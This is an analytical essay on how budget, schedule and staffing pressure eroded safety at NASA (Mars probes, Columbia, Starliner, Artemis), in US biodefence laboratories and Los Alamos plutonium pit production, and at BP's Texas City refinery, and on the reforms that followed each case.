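NASA applied Goldin's slogan, "faster, better, cheaper", most fully to robotic science missions. It built many small probes instead of one huge one every decade, and accepted that some would fail. In *Faster, Better, Cheaper* (2001), Howard McCurdy, a scholar of public administration, counted 16 such missions, 10 of which succeeded and 6 of which failed. All 16 together cost less than *Cassini*, a large probe to Saturn.

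Four of the failures came in 1999, including those of the two main spacecraft in that year's Mars programme. In September, *Mars Climate Orbiter* flew too deep into the Martian atmosphere. Software at Lockheed Martin had reported the effect of small thruster firings in pound-seconds, but the navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory expected newton-seconds, so they underestimated each firing by a factor of 4.45. NASA's investigators also found that the navigation team was too small, was looking after more than one spacecraft, and knew too little about this one. Some navigators had noticed that the numbers didn't fit, but they raised it informally instead of using the procedure for reporting anomalies.

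NASA then lost *Mars Polar Lander* in December, probably because its software shut down the engines too early. An independent review under Thomas Young, a retired aerospace executive, found that the two missions together had been underfunded by at least 30%. The positions of the planets fixed the launch date, and NASA had fixed the price, the rocket and the scientific goals, so engineers could save only on testing, staff and margins. They had also left out the radio equipment for sending back data during the landing, which made it much harder to learn from the loss.

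Robotic missions may still be a good bargain even if 6 in 16 fail. If a small mission costs a tenth as much as a large one that never fails, the price of one large mission buys ten small ones, of which about six would succeed. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a shuttle with seven people on board.

The Mars programme also recovered. NASA cancelled the lander it had planned for 2001 and gave later missions more money, more tests and more outside review. The next nine main spacecraft it sent to Mars, up to the *Perseverance* rover in 2021, all arrived safely. If missions had still been failing half the time, the chance of nine successes in a row would have been about 1 in 500. Experience and better technology must explain part of the improvement. NASA had also largely given up on "cheaper", as some of the later missions cost over $2 billion.

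### How foam became a maintenance problem

*Columbia* took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam the size of a briefcase broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. On 1 February, as the shuttle returned to Earth, hot gas entered the damaged wing and destroyed the shuttle, killing all seven astronauts.

NASA had designed the shuttle on the assumption that debris from the tank would not strike the orbiter. The specifications did not allow the tank to shed debris from critical areas, and they required the heat shield to withstand an impact of only 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly that of a penny dropped from one foot. But on the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged so many of the heat-resistant tiles that technicians had to replace more than 300. Orbiters came back from later flights with an average of 143 dents. Because they came back, engineers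 and managers increasingly treated foam damage as something to repair between flights.

The worst pieces came from a foam ramp where the tank was attached to the orbiter. When the ramp lost a large piece in 1983, NASA recorded an in-flight anomaly, which had to be resolved before the next launch. NASA closed the record after technicians had repaired the orbiter, without correcting the cause of the foam loss. After another loss in 1992, one office called the damage an "accepted flight risk" and another said it was not a safety issue. In October 2002 the ramp lost foam again, and the debris tore the insulation on a booster, but managers refused to record an anomaly. They asked the tank project to find the cause, set a deadline that fell after the next launch, and then postponed it until after *Columbia*'s flight.

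At the readiness review on 31 October 2002, the tank project's manager argued that no foam strike in 112 flights had endangered an orbiter, and that nothing about the ramp had changed. The ramp's design had in fact changed. The headquarters safety office added its estimate of a 99% chance that no foam would come off the same area. The office had left out earlier losses and included the ramp on the other side of the tank, which had never lost foam. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted seven losses, including *Columbia*'s own, in the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10%. At that rate, about four more probably occurred on the 41 flights without such pictures.

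The board called this the normalisation of deviance, and according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, Vaughan herself wrote most of the board's chapter comparing the two accidents. But NASA examined the foam less carefully than it had the O-rings. It accepted foam strikes largely because earlier shuttles had survived them, and did very little engineering analysis.

In December 1988 debris from a booster hit the shuttle *Atlantis*, and Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm. After landing, engineers counted 707 marks and found that a tile was missing. A thick aluminium plate happened to lie under the missing tile, and the mission's commander thought the heat might otherwise have burned through. NASA stopped using the material that had come off the booster, but it did not conclude more generally that debris could destroy an orbiter.

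### The deadline of 19 February 2004

By 2001 the space station was $4 billion over budget, and the White House put NASA on a kind of probation. If the agency could complete a reduced version on time and within budget, it might be allowed to build more. The last American piece of the reduced version was a module called Node 2, and planners worked out that a shuttle could launch it on 19 February 2004.

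The date was realistic when NASA approved it, but technical problems then used up the slack. By late summer 2002 NASA needed ten launches in less than 16 months. Managers planned work over the winter holidays, reduced some testing and prepared to add a third shift. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the launch. Sean O'Keefe, who had presented the plan to Congress while at the White House budget office, was by then NASA's administrator. His monthly briefings from the shuttle and station managers were largely about how many days of slack remained.

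Senior managers told the board that there had been no undue pressure, but many staff said there had been, and the board believed the staff. It also thought the deadline had probably influenced the October decision on the foam, because a pause to find the cause would have delayed the next flight, kept the station's crew in orbit beyond their 180-day limit and made it impossible to launch Node 2 on time. No document shows a manager weighing the foam problem against the deadline, but, as with *Challenger*, the schedule made it much more convenient to fly than to delay.

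### The refused requests for pictures

NASA's photo analysts saw the foam strike on film the day after launch, but no camera had a clear view of where it hit. Engineers formed a team to assess the damage. Their computer model had been built for pieces hundreds of times smaller, so they needed a picture of the wing, which military satellites or telescopes might have been able to take.

Employees made three separate attempts to get pictures. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team that ran the flight, heard about the requests on 22 January and tried to find out who had an official requirement for pictures. She didn't reach the engineers on the damage team, who had passed their request up through their own department. She then had the approach to the military called off. One of those engineers, Rodney Rocha, wrote an e-mail calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but never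 sent it.

The engineers were in a worse position than Boisjoly had been in 1986. They had to show that the wing was probably damaged to justify taking pictures of it, but they needed the pictures to show that. The safety staff at the meetings did not support them. Ham believed that foam could not seriously damage the orbiter and that the crew could do little about any damage. She had reread the October argument for flying with foam loss and called it "lousy" in an e-mail, but she was concerned about whether it would delay the next mission.

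Both of her beliefs were probably wrong. In July 2003 investigators fired a piece of foam at a wing panel and made a hole about 16 inches across. The board concluded that if NASA had discovered the damage within the first week, it might have been able to launch *Atlantis* in time to rescue the crew, at considerable risk. Pictures from orbit might not have shown the hole clearly, but a spacewalk could have established whether it was there.

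### What NASA changed after *Columbia*

Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who chaired the board, said the organisational cause of the accident was NASA's loss of its system of checks and balances, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. The board made 29 recommendations, 15 of which NASA had to carry out before the next flight. Its main structural proposal, which borrowed from the nuclear navy and SUBSAFE, was an independent technical authority whose engineers would own the technical standards, decide on every waiver, have no responsibility for cost or schedule, and be funded directly by headquarters.

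| Reform | Who paid | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| NASA Engineering and Safety Center, 2003 | Headquarters | Still gives independent technical advice, but cannot stop a flight |
| Independent technical authority, 2005 | Headquarters | Moved to the centres from 2006, outside the programmes' budgets |
| Formal dissent, in the project rules from 2007 | No separate budget | Still in the rules |
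| Trained mission managers and heat-shield inspections in orbit, 2005 | The shuttle programme | Inspections ended with the shuttle in 2011 |

The Engineering and Safety Center, based at NASA's Langley centre in Virginia, has changed least. Anyone at NASA can ask it to study a problem, and it brings in specialists from other centres, universities and companies to run their own tests. An engineer in Rocha's position could now get a second opinion that his managers did not pay for, though they could still ignore it.

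Technical authority lost some of its independence much sooner. Under O'Keefe, senior engineers in each discipline got their authority from the chief engineer in Washington. Michael Griffin, who succeeded him in April 2005, passed the authority through the centre directors to their engineering departments. There was a reasonable case for this, because those departments had the staff and knew the hardware, while a few specialists who answered to Washington could easily become isolated. Programme managers still did not control the engineers' pay. But centre directors depend on large programmes for work and jobs, which gives them a reason to keep those programmes moving.

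The dissent procedure lets anyone who disagrees with a decision put the objection in writing and take it up the hierarchy, if necessary to the administrator. The principle had a public test in June 2006, before the procedure was in the project rules. Foam had come off the tank again on the first flight after *Columbia*, and engineers had not yet fixed every place where it might break loose. O'Connor, who had returned to NASA as head of safety, and the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, both recommended against launching *Discovery*. Griffin overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the orbiter, and that waiting would create more schedule pressure later. O'Connor and Scolese accepted the decision and didn't appeal. The flight went well, though that proves little about who was right. Their objection had reached the person who made the decision,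 unlike the objections to launching *Challenger* in 1986.

NASA also made the Mission Management Team meet every day, after it had met only five times during *Columbia*'s 16-day flight. Crews inspected the heat shield on every mission, and for most flights a second shuttle could be made ready for a rescue. The shuttle flew 22 more times without an accident before it retired in 2011. Those flights alone are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as about 13%. The inspections are better evidence for the reforms, because crews now looked for damage that NASA had previously assumed to be harmless.

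In 2005 seven members of the task group that reviewed NASA's return to flight doubted that attitudes had changed. They added their own observations to the group's report, and SpaceRef published a text in which they described the organisational problems as "still pervasive throughout the human spaceflight programs". One of the seven, the former astronaut Susan Helms, later chaired the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel.

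### Starliner

After the shuttle, NASA decided to buy rides to the space station. In 2014 it gave Boeing a fixed-price contract for $4.2 billion and SpaceX one for $2.6 billion. It wanted two different spacecraft so that it would still have one if the other was grounded. Under a fixed price, the company bears most of the cost of a delay or an extra test. Boeing had lost more than $2 billion on its spacecraft, Starliner, by 2025.

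In December 2019, on Starliner's first uncrewed flight, software errors kept the spacecraft from reaching the station and could have destroyed the spacecraft. NASA classified the flight as a "high visibility close call" and announced an assessment of Boeing's safety culture. Some thrusters failed on both that flight and the second uncrewed flight, in 2022. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) reports that Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, thought the inquiries into those failures had stopped before finding the direct cause. NASA and Boeing had still gone on to fly a crew.

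Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams took off in Boeing's Starliner capsule in June 2024 for a mission of about eight to 14 days. As they approached the station, several thrusters failed and the capsule temporarily lost full control of its movement. The crew and flight controllers recovered enough thrusters to dock. "We almost did have a really terrible day," Amit Kshatriya, NASA's associate administrator, said later, as quoted in FOX 35 Orlando's *Boeing Starliner* (2026).

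In the report that NASA published on 19 February 2026, investigators put much of the blame on NASA itself. NASA (2026) said in its release that the aim of having two crew providers had influenced engineering and operational decisions. The investigators also pointed to mistrust between NASA's and Boeing's teams, and to more than 30 launch attempts, which had worn people down and added to the pressure to fly. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) quotes Isaacman's summary that "programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds". A second provider was meant to improve safety by ensuring that NASA did not have to rely on one spacecraft, but the aim of having one became a reason to accept weak evidence that Starliner was ready.

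Isaacman also said that NASA's "limited-touch" approach had left the agency without enough knowledge of the spacecraft to certify it with confidence, and that NASA had not applied "insight versus oversight" consistently. The *Columbia* board had found much the same weakness in the 1996 shuttle contract. The type of contract can't fully explain this weakness, though, because SpaceX worked under a similar one and has flown crews routinely since 2020. That year, NASA's programme manager suggested that the agency had examined SpaceX more closely because its methods were unfamiliar.

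NASA's rules define a Type A mishap, the most serious class, as one that costs at least $2 million, destroys a crewed craft or involves an unexpected loss of controlled flight. The Starliner flight cost the government about $200 million, by Isaacman's estimate, but people inside NASA resisted the label, and the agency took 20 months to apply it. The delay mattered because a board from outside the programme normally investigates a mishap. NASA did not charter an independent team until February 2025, so for eight months the people who had argued for the flight led the search for what had gone wrong.

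In 2024 NASA correctly put the burden of proof on showing that a crew's return would be safe, which it had failed to do in 2003. Boeing was confident that Starliner could bring its crew, Wilmore and Williams, home safely, but NASA could not show that the thrusters would work and sent the capsule back empty. It landed without trouble that September, so the two would probably have survived the trip. Instead NASA accepted a long and embarrassing delay, and they came home in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025, after more than nine months in space.

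### The safety panel's warning and Artemis

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel advises NASA but has no power to stop it from acting. NASASpaceflight (2026) calls the panel powerful, whereas the *Columbia* board described it as "often not very influential". All nine members resigned in September 2003 after criticism that they had failed to prevent the accident, and NASA then appointed replacements.

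The panel's report on 2025 came out six days after the Starliner investigation. Nearly 4,000 of NASA's roughly 18,000 employees had agreed to leave during the year, and the panel warned that the agency's staff would shrink to its smallest since 1960, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. NASA was also relying more on service contracts. Safety+Health's *NASA advisory panel looks at contractor safety, Mars mission risks* explains that under these contracts NASA buys a service and does not oversee how the company develops and produces the equipment. The two trends make each other worse, because checking a spacecraft that someone else designed takes experienced engineers, and engineers gain much of that experience by building spacecraft.

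The panel recommended that NASA change how it decides what to buy and how to buy it, declare mishaps and serious close calls promptly, and reconsider its plan for Artemis III, which was to land astronauts on the Moon. In its response, NASA quoted Isaacman as saying that the agency was already making changes, including turning contractors' jobs into civil service posts. That reverses the policy of the 1990s, but new employees will need years to build up the experience NASA lost when staff left in 2025. Isaacman also wanted more frequent launches. Crews and engineers lose practice during long gaps between flights, so launching more often might improve safety, provided that NASA has enough people to study each flight before the next.

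Two days after the panel's report, NASA announced that Artemis III would no longer attempt a landing and that the first landing would move to Artemis IV. The panel had objected to the number of things NASA planned to do for the first time on one mission. If a mission depends on ten untried steps and each has a 95% chance of working, all ten will work only about 60% of the time. Spreading the steps over two flights helps because engineers can correct what fails on the first flight before a crew depends on it near the Moon. NASA kept its 2028 target for the landing, so any further delay to the test flights will leave less time for those corrections.

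## New mandates for biodefence laboratories and plutonium work, 2001 to 2026

Two American programmes received large budgets and much bigger tasks, whereas NASA's managers in the 1990s had to do the same work with less money. The two programmes could not find skilled people as fast as the work grew, and outside oversight lagged further behind. The first, biodefence research, aims to protect people from biological weapons and expanded after the anthrax letters of 2001. The second produces plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, for which Congress set yearly targets in 2014. That work falls mainly on Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico.

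### The biodefence expansion

In September and October 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to two senators and several news organisations, and five people died. Congress then funded new research into vaccines, treatments and detectors, and the spending reached about $1 billion a year. Much of this research needed high-containment laboratories, which American guidelines grade by biosafety level. Level 3 laboratories handle agents that can spread through the air and may kill, such as anthrax, while level 4 laboratories handle the most dangerous agents, such as Ebola.

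State health departments almost doubled their level 3 laboratories, from 71 in 2002 to 139 in 2003. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) also gives figures for laboratories registered with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. Anyone who holds "select agents", the germs and toxins listed as especially dangerous, must register.

| Registered with or employed by the CDC | 2004 | 2008 | Change |
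|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions with level 3 laboratories | 150 | 242 | +61% |
| Level 3 laboratories | 415 | 1,362 | +228% |
| People approved for access to select agents | 8,335 | 10,365 | +24% |
| Inspectors | 25 | 28 | +12% |
| Oversight budget | $14.2 million | $12.1 million | −15% |

Each inspector had about 17 laboratories to cover in 2004 and 49 in 2008. Some of this growth may reflect how laboratories were counted, because an institution could register either one room or a whole suite as a laboratory. The number of institutions per inspector, a steadier measure, still rose by more than 40% while the budget shrank. GAO found that nobody had evaluated how this affected the quality of inspections. There were also no national training standards for people starting work in the new laboratories.

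A level 3 laboratory that held no select agents did not have to register. GAO asked 12 federal agencies how many high-containment laboratories the country had, but none of them knew or was responsible for finding out. No one had worked out how many the country needed either, because each agency had built for its own purposes from its own budget. GAO thought this understandable in an emergency, but the government still had no plan more than seven years later. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) found that there was still no assessment of national need. In the United Kingdom, by contrast, a new laboratory of this kind needed the regulator's consent or a licence before starting work, so the regulator at least knew it existed.

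Each American institution assessed the risk of its own laboratories, but no one added the risks together. The problem went beyond structural secrecy, because nobody knew the combined risk.

The expansion also gave some 2,000 more people access to dangerous agents between 2004 and 2008 alone. In August 2008 the FBI alleged that the anthrax letters had come from Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who had worked for 28 years at the biodefence institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He had died the week before, so no court tested the case. If the FBI was right, the government responded to an attack by one of its own biodefence scientists by giving more people access to such agents. The institute already had safety problems before the expansion. Seven months after the letters, Army inspectors found anthrax outside its secure area and reported that inadequately trained junior staff sometimes supervised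 safety.

### The CDC's mistakes in 2014

On 5 June 2014 a scientist in the CDC's bioterrorism laboratory in Atlanta prepared samples of anthrax and other bacteria for research in lower-level laboratories. HealthDay's *CDC Lab Workers May Have Been Exposed to Anthrax* explains that workers there did not wear proper protection because they believed the bacteria were dead. Eight days later, staff clearing up the original plates saw that anthrax had grown on them. The CDC treated or monitored dozens of employees, but none fell ill.

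The scientist assumed that the preparation had killed the bacteria, and the colleagues assumed that a high-containment laboratory would not send them anything live. No senior scientist had reviewed a written plan for the work, and such a review might have led someone to question the first assumption. The laboratory had made a similar mistake in 2006, when it sent outside laboratories anthrax material that it wrongly believed to be harmless.

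A second CDC laboratory had meanwhile contaminated a sample of a relatively mild bird flu with the deadly H5N1 strain and sent it to the Department of Agriculture. The department's scientists told the flu laboratory about the contamination on 23 May, but the CDC's senior leaders did not learn of it until more than six weeks later, while they were already investigating the anthrax incident. CDC investigators blamed the delay mainly on poor professional judgement and on unclear reporting rules, which did not say that an unauthorised transfer counted as a release. The CDC shares responsibility for those rules with the Department of Agriculture, and if its own scientists could not tell what to report, scientists at other laboratories probably could not either.

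Inspectors from the Department of Agriculture visited the CDC's laboratories in late June and early July. Pharma Manufacturing's *Anthrax, Bird Flu Probe Reveals Serious Biosafety Lapses by CDC* (2014) reports that they found staff had carried unidentified material between laboratories in Ziploc bags and kept anthrax in refrigerators in an unrestricted hallway. The CDC received these findings on 10 July and published its own, less damaging report the next day without them. It may not have had time to revise the report, but anyone who read only that report would have thought the anthrax incident was a more isolated mistake than it was.

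In January 2015 a group of outside experts on laboratory safety told the CDC's director that leaders' commitment to safety had been inconsistent and insufficient, and that safety was not part of the agency's culture. Some staff feared the consequences of reporting an accident. The experts also warned the CDC not to regard itself as special, since it is subject to the same rules as other laboratories.

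### Live anthrax from Dugway

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah, supplied other laboratories with anthrax that it had treated to kill the spores. On 22 May 2015 a commercial laboratory in Maryland told the Pentagon that one of these samples contained live spores. According to GAO, Dugway sent 575 shipments of live anthrax between 2004 and 2015. They went to 194 laboratories and contractors, some abroad. The Los Angeles Times article *Army says failures in leadership at biodefense lab led to mishandled anthrax* (2016) reports that 31 workers received antibiotics and that nobody fell ill.

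Dugway's staff relied on their procedure for killing the spores and on a test for any that survived, and the laboratories that bought the material trusted Dugway's work. Regulators did not treat dead spores as select agents, so they had no reason to check the parcels. As a result, Dugway's certificates went unquestioned for 11 years, much as the forged steel certificates did in the submarine programme, though Dugway's were not forged.

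The Pentagon's first review, in July 2015, blamed the procedures. Defense One's *You're Safe-ish from Anthrax, For Now* (2015) quotes its finding that staff "appear to have followed their own protocols correctly". The treatment did not always work, and the test afterwards was too weak to show this. Testing only part of a batch can miss a few live spores. If ten are scattered at random through a batch and the tester examines a twentieth of it, there is a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of finding none. Every clean result still made Dugway's staff more confident in the treatment.

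The Army's own investigation, finished that December, was harder on individuals and recommended that the Army consider disciplining a dozen current and former employees. According to PBS's *Safety flaws at Army lab led to mistaken shipments of live anthrax*, the investigators said that William King, a former commander, had "repeatedly deflected blame" and minimised earlier incidents that should have led to improvements. But Federal News Network reported that the investigators could not conclusively link management lapses to the live shipments, and that they pointed to wider failures across the Defense Department.

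The two accounts are compatible. Weak procedures explain why the spores survived, and a leadership that treated earlier incidents as minor may explain why nobody re-examined those procedures. Dugway's managers also had a public warning in June 2014, when the CDC made the same kind of mistake, but Dugway kept shipping for another 11 months, until a customer noticed the problem.

### The halt at Los Alamos

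During the Cold War, the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made more than a thousand plutonium pits a year, until production stopped after a 1989 FBI raid over environmental crimes. Los Alamos then made about 30 for the arsenal between 2007 and the early 2010s, and never more than 11 in one year. The 2014 law required at least 10 in fiscal year 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2025). The goal is to make 80 a year by about 2030, with 30 from Los Alamos and 50 from a new plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a partly independent agency within the Department of Energy, is responsible for both sites.

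When Congress set these targets, much of the higher-risk work in the Los Alamos plutonium building had stopped. Too much plutonium in one place can start a nuclear chain reaction. The burst of radiation can kill anyone nearby, although there would be no nuclear explosion. Accidents of this kind killed three people at Los Alamos between 1945 and 1958. Criticality safety engineers prevent such accidents by working out how much material may be in each place and how far apart it must be kept.

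In August 2011 technicians at Los Alamos placed several plutonium rods close together to take a photograph. A supervisor who saw the danger had them move the rods apart by hand, although everyone should have left the room first. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, link this near miss to the resignation of criticality safety staff and the closure of the building for several years. Most of the laboratory's criticality safety engineers had left by 2013, some of them frustrated that managers did not take their advice seriously.

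In June 2013 the laboratory's director stopped most of the plutonium work. Lower-risk operations restarted fairly soon, but the higher-risk ones returned gradually over about the next three years, because engineers had to review their procedures first and there were too few engineers to do it quickly. A bigger equipment budget could not have shortened the delay much, because the experienced engineers who could have trained new ones had left. The shortage reduced production far more than employing enough safety staff would have, although some managers had seen those staff as a brake on production.

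### Targets, output and cost in 2026

Los Alamos finished its first new pit of the quality required for the arsenal in October 2024, just after the end of the fiscal year in which the law required ten. NNSA treats the number the laboratory has made since then as classified, and officials' descriptions of it are hard to compare. In January 2026 the laboratory's director, Thom Mason, said it had exceeded all its objectives (Defense Daily, *Director Says LANL Exceeds Pit Production Objectives*). In April Chris Wright, the Energy Secretary, told Congress that it had "just begun" production (Salem 2026, *EnergySec*). A month later an NNSA official, David Beck, said output would triple by the end of the year. These statements could all be true if the objectives were low. Tripling could mean going from 3 pits to 9 or from 10 to 30, and only the second would match the legal target of 30 for 2026.

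NNSA has raised the target anyway. In a February 2026 memo, Beck asked Los Alamos to make at least 60 pits a year. Arms Control Association's *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* gives the deadline as the end of 2028. Three years before the memo, NNSA had expected Los Alamos to become capable of making 30 a year in 2030 and to need two more years to do so reliably. Beck was asking for twice that output more than three years sooner. NNSA is also studying the effects of making up to 80 pits a year at Los Alamos and 125 at Savannah River, although national policy is still 30 and 50.

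Savannah River will not relieve Los Alamos soon. NNSA now expects to finish the plant in September 2035, at a cost of over $22 billion, and approved full construction of its main building only in October 2026. Across all NNSA's major projects under construction, cost overruns grew from about $2.1 billion in 2023 to $4.8 billion in June 2025, as ENR reported. GAO recommended in 2020 that NNSA draw up one schedule for all its plutonium work, and Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026) lists this among the recommendations NNSA has still not carried out. Without a common schedule, managers at Los Alamos can see that gloveboxes are late but cannot easily tell whether a shortage of engineers will hold up the work for longer. In April 2026 NNSA also had no lifetime cost estimate for pit production that met GAO's standards.

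The case for hurrying is also in dispute. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, concluded in 2006 that most pits would last for at least 100 years, and those in the arsenal are now roughly 37 to 48 years old. In 2019 it urged NNSA to restore production "as expeditiously as possible". NNSA released a summary of JASON's latest study in August 2026. Spaulding and Asplund, who oppose the expansion on arms control grounds, read the study as repeating the advice to restore production but without the urgency. A government may want new pits for new warheads however slowly the old ones age. But if ageing is the reason for making them, a delay of a few years for safety would do little harm.

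### Why the money arrives before the people

Setty (2026), in *GAO Finds Workforce Slump In Nuclear Weapons Agency*, reports that the number of mission-critical employees at NNSA has kept falling amid the highest workload since the Cold War. Los Alamos has been moving its plutonium building to round-the-clock operation. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes more than four crews working 40 hours each, and each crew needs its own supervisors and safety support. Maintenance crews also lose the nights and weekends when the building used to be quiet.

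Recruitment alone does not solve the problem. Suppose a laboratory with 100 experienced staff has to double in size in two years, and a tenth of the experienced staff leave each year. It ends up with 81 of them among 200 employees. If each of the 119 newcomers takes up a quarter of an experienced colleague's time, training occupies the equivalent of about 30 experienced people and leaves 51 for other work. The laboratory then has about half as much experienced labour as before for a larger task.

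The biodefence figures fit this pattern only loosely, because nobody recorded how experienced the new staff were. They do show that the number of laboratories grew much faster than the number of approved workers, which in turn grew faster than the number of inspectors. Construction firms can build a laboratory in two or three years if Congress funds it, but an agency must request inspectors separately, often in another budget, and has little reason to do so before something goes wrong.

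One remedy is to train people before they face the hazard. NNSA is building a centre at Savannah River where future pit workers can practise without nuclear material, and because the plant will open late, they will have years to do so. New staff at Los Alamos have to learn while production is rising.

Scaling up can be dangerous even when the staff have done the job before. On 28 October 2026 plutonium residue caught fire inside a sealed safety box at Savannah River, in work unrelated to pits. La Nación's *Fire suppression system failed at a South Carolina lab* reports that workers had handled small amounts before but were dealing that day with "orders of magnitude greater quantities". The extinguisher failed, the fire burned for 45 minutes, and security held up some firefighters because they had the wrong badges. Nobody found any contamination. NNSA stressed that the public had never been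 at risk, while Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists called it almost a miracle that the consequences were not worse.

### The shrinking safety board

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988, after decades in which the weapons plants had largely supervised themselves. The board investigates and makes recommendations to the Energy Secretary but, according to AllGov's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, cannot enforce them. By contrast, the director of Naval Reactors, which formally belongs to NNSA, can refuse to let a reactor run.

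By August 2026 only one of the board's five seats was filled, because successive administrations of both parties had left the others vacant. The board therefore lacked the quorum it needs to make formal recommendations, according to *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), a campaigning article from nuclear-news. That summer the board's chair wrote to Congress that it had been refused unredacted reports from senior officials, operational databases and schedules of highly hazardous work, as Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*. Without those schedules, inspectors cannot arrange to be present during the hazardous work.

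The board still informs the public about some accidents, so the article's claim that the public is no longer informed goes too far. The board reported on the Savannah River fire in December. It had also warned Congress about a fire in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet for handling plutonium, at Los Alamos in June. Horwath (2026), in *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos*, says the board counted it as the fourth preventable one since 2023, and that most gloveboxes in the building lack the required automatic fire suppression. But the board can only advise, so it depends on access and publicity. A closed database therefore weakens it more than it would weaken a regulator that could shut the building until someone opened the database.

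### What the reforms achieved

All these organisations began with stand-downs. The CDC closed both laboratories and stopped shipping its most dangerous material. The Army froze similar work in 2015 and, according to The Scientist's *DoD under investigation for pathogen handling mistakes*, gave its laboratories ten days to report on their own safety. A stand-down ends the immediate danger, but ten days is very little time to find errors like those Dugway had missed for 11 years. In December 2014, five months after the CDC's closures, another CDC laboratory sent the wrong Ebola samples to colleagues who were not equipped for live virus. Again nobody fell ill. The halt at Los Alamos was much more thorough, because engineers reviewed the work before it restarted. Los Alamos has had no fatal criticality accident since, but it had already gone 55 years without one before the halt.

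The CDC also created a single point of accountability for laboratory safety, according to ISHN's *CDC director releases after action report on recent anthrax incident*. This removed one source of confusion, but there is little evidence of its effect on accidents. The Army's investigation led to 35 recommendations. GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) found that the Defense Department had made progress on them but had no way to measure whether the changes were working.

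Reporting improved slowly. More than a year after the flu incident, the CDC still lacked a key policy on reporting laboratory accidents, according to a USA Today article in the record of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Continuing Concerns with the Federal Select Agent Program* (2015). The CDC and the Department of Agriculture have since published yearly counts of reported releases from laboratories that hold select agents. These counts help identify recurring errors, but like counts of near misses, they depend on people's willingness to report.

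The evidence for outside checks is stronger. A commercial customer found Dugway's live anthrax, Department of Agriculture scientists found the contaminated flu, and the department's inspectors found the anthrax in the hallway. CDC inspectors later found anthrax outside its primary containment at Dugway. These cases probably exaggerate the value of outsiders, since mistakes that insiders catch early seldom become public. But in each case the outsiders physically had the material or could walk through the rooms, and the safety board has been losing that kind of access.

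## Cost pressure in companies, 2005 to 2026

Governments set the budgets and deadlines for most of the programmes described so far. In companies, pressure comes from owners and competitors, and senior managers pass it down as targets for cost and output. The oil company BP and the aircraft maker Boeing each had another serious accident within a few years of promising to reform.

### The explosion at Texas City

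BP acquired the Texas City refinery, near Houston, when it merged with the American company Amoco in 1999. On 23 March 2005, operators were restarting a unit there after maintenance. According to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), a report by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control room display showed 7.9 feet.

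The tower overflowed, and liquid shot out of a 1950s vent stack that had no flare to burn off escaping vapour. A vapour cloud formed, and an idling truck probably ignited it. The explosion killed 15 contract workers in and around temporary office trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the vent system. It injured another 180 people.

In the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups. Operators had not reported this, and managers had not checked the computer records that showed it. This drift resembled Rasmussen's unrecorded shortcuts more than NASA's formal reviews of the O-rings. Eight earlier incidents had involved the same vent system, and BP had investigated only two of them as safety incidents.

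### Cuts ordered from London

Between 1992 and 1999, first under Amoco and then under BP, the Texas City refinery's fixed costs fell by 52% and its maintenance spending by 41%. In 1999 BP's chief executive told the merged company to cut each business unit's cash costs by at least 25% within about two years, and the head of refining told his managers that this was a directive. One refinery manager refused to make the full cut because he thought it was unsafe after years of earlier cuts. Texas City's managers reduced their costs by about 23% in a single year. They cut inspection and maintenance staff, fire drills and the central training organisation.

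In 2002 a new site director found the refinery's equipment "in complete decline" and ordered a study, which he shared with executives in London. The study found more than 80 leaks of oil or gas in two years, warned of a major accident and recommended spending another $235 million on maintenance. Two months later BP's vice-president for refining told managers that the business was in financial "crisis mode". The manager of the part of the refinery that later exploded told supervisors not to compromise safety, but also not to start any new training courses.

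Three people died in accidents at BP's Texas City refinery in 2004, and a ruptured pipe caused a $30 million fire. Late that year BP's managers in London asked for a 25% cut in the refinery's 2005 budget. The refinery's manager objected and got less than half of the cut reversed, although the refinery had just made over $1 billion, more than any other in BP. A site plan dated 15 March 2005, eight days before the explosion, included the warning that Texas City would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

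These documents connect money to safety much more directly than anything in the *Challenger* record. One apparent contradiction is that an industry benchmark showed Texas City spending more on maintenance than similar refineries. But repairs after a breakdown usually cost more than regular upkeep, and breakdowns accounted for much of a 33% rise in the refinery's maintenance spending in 2003 and 2004. BP's managers treated the high spending as waste rather than a result of neglect, and responded to the benchmark by setting a goal of cutting maintenance by 25%.

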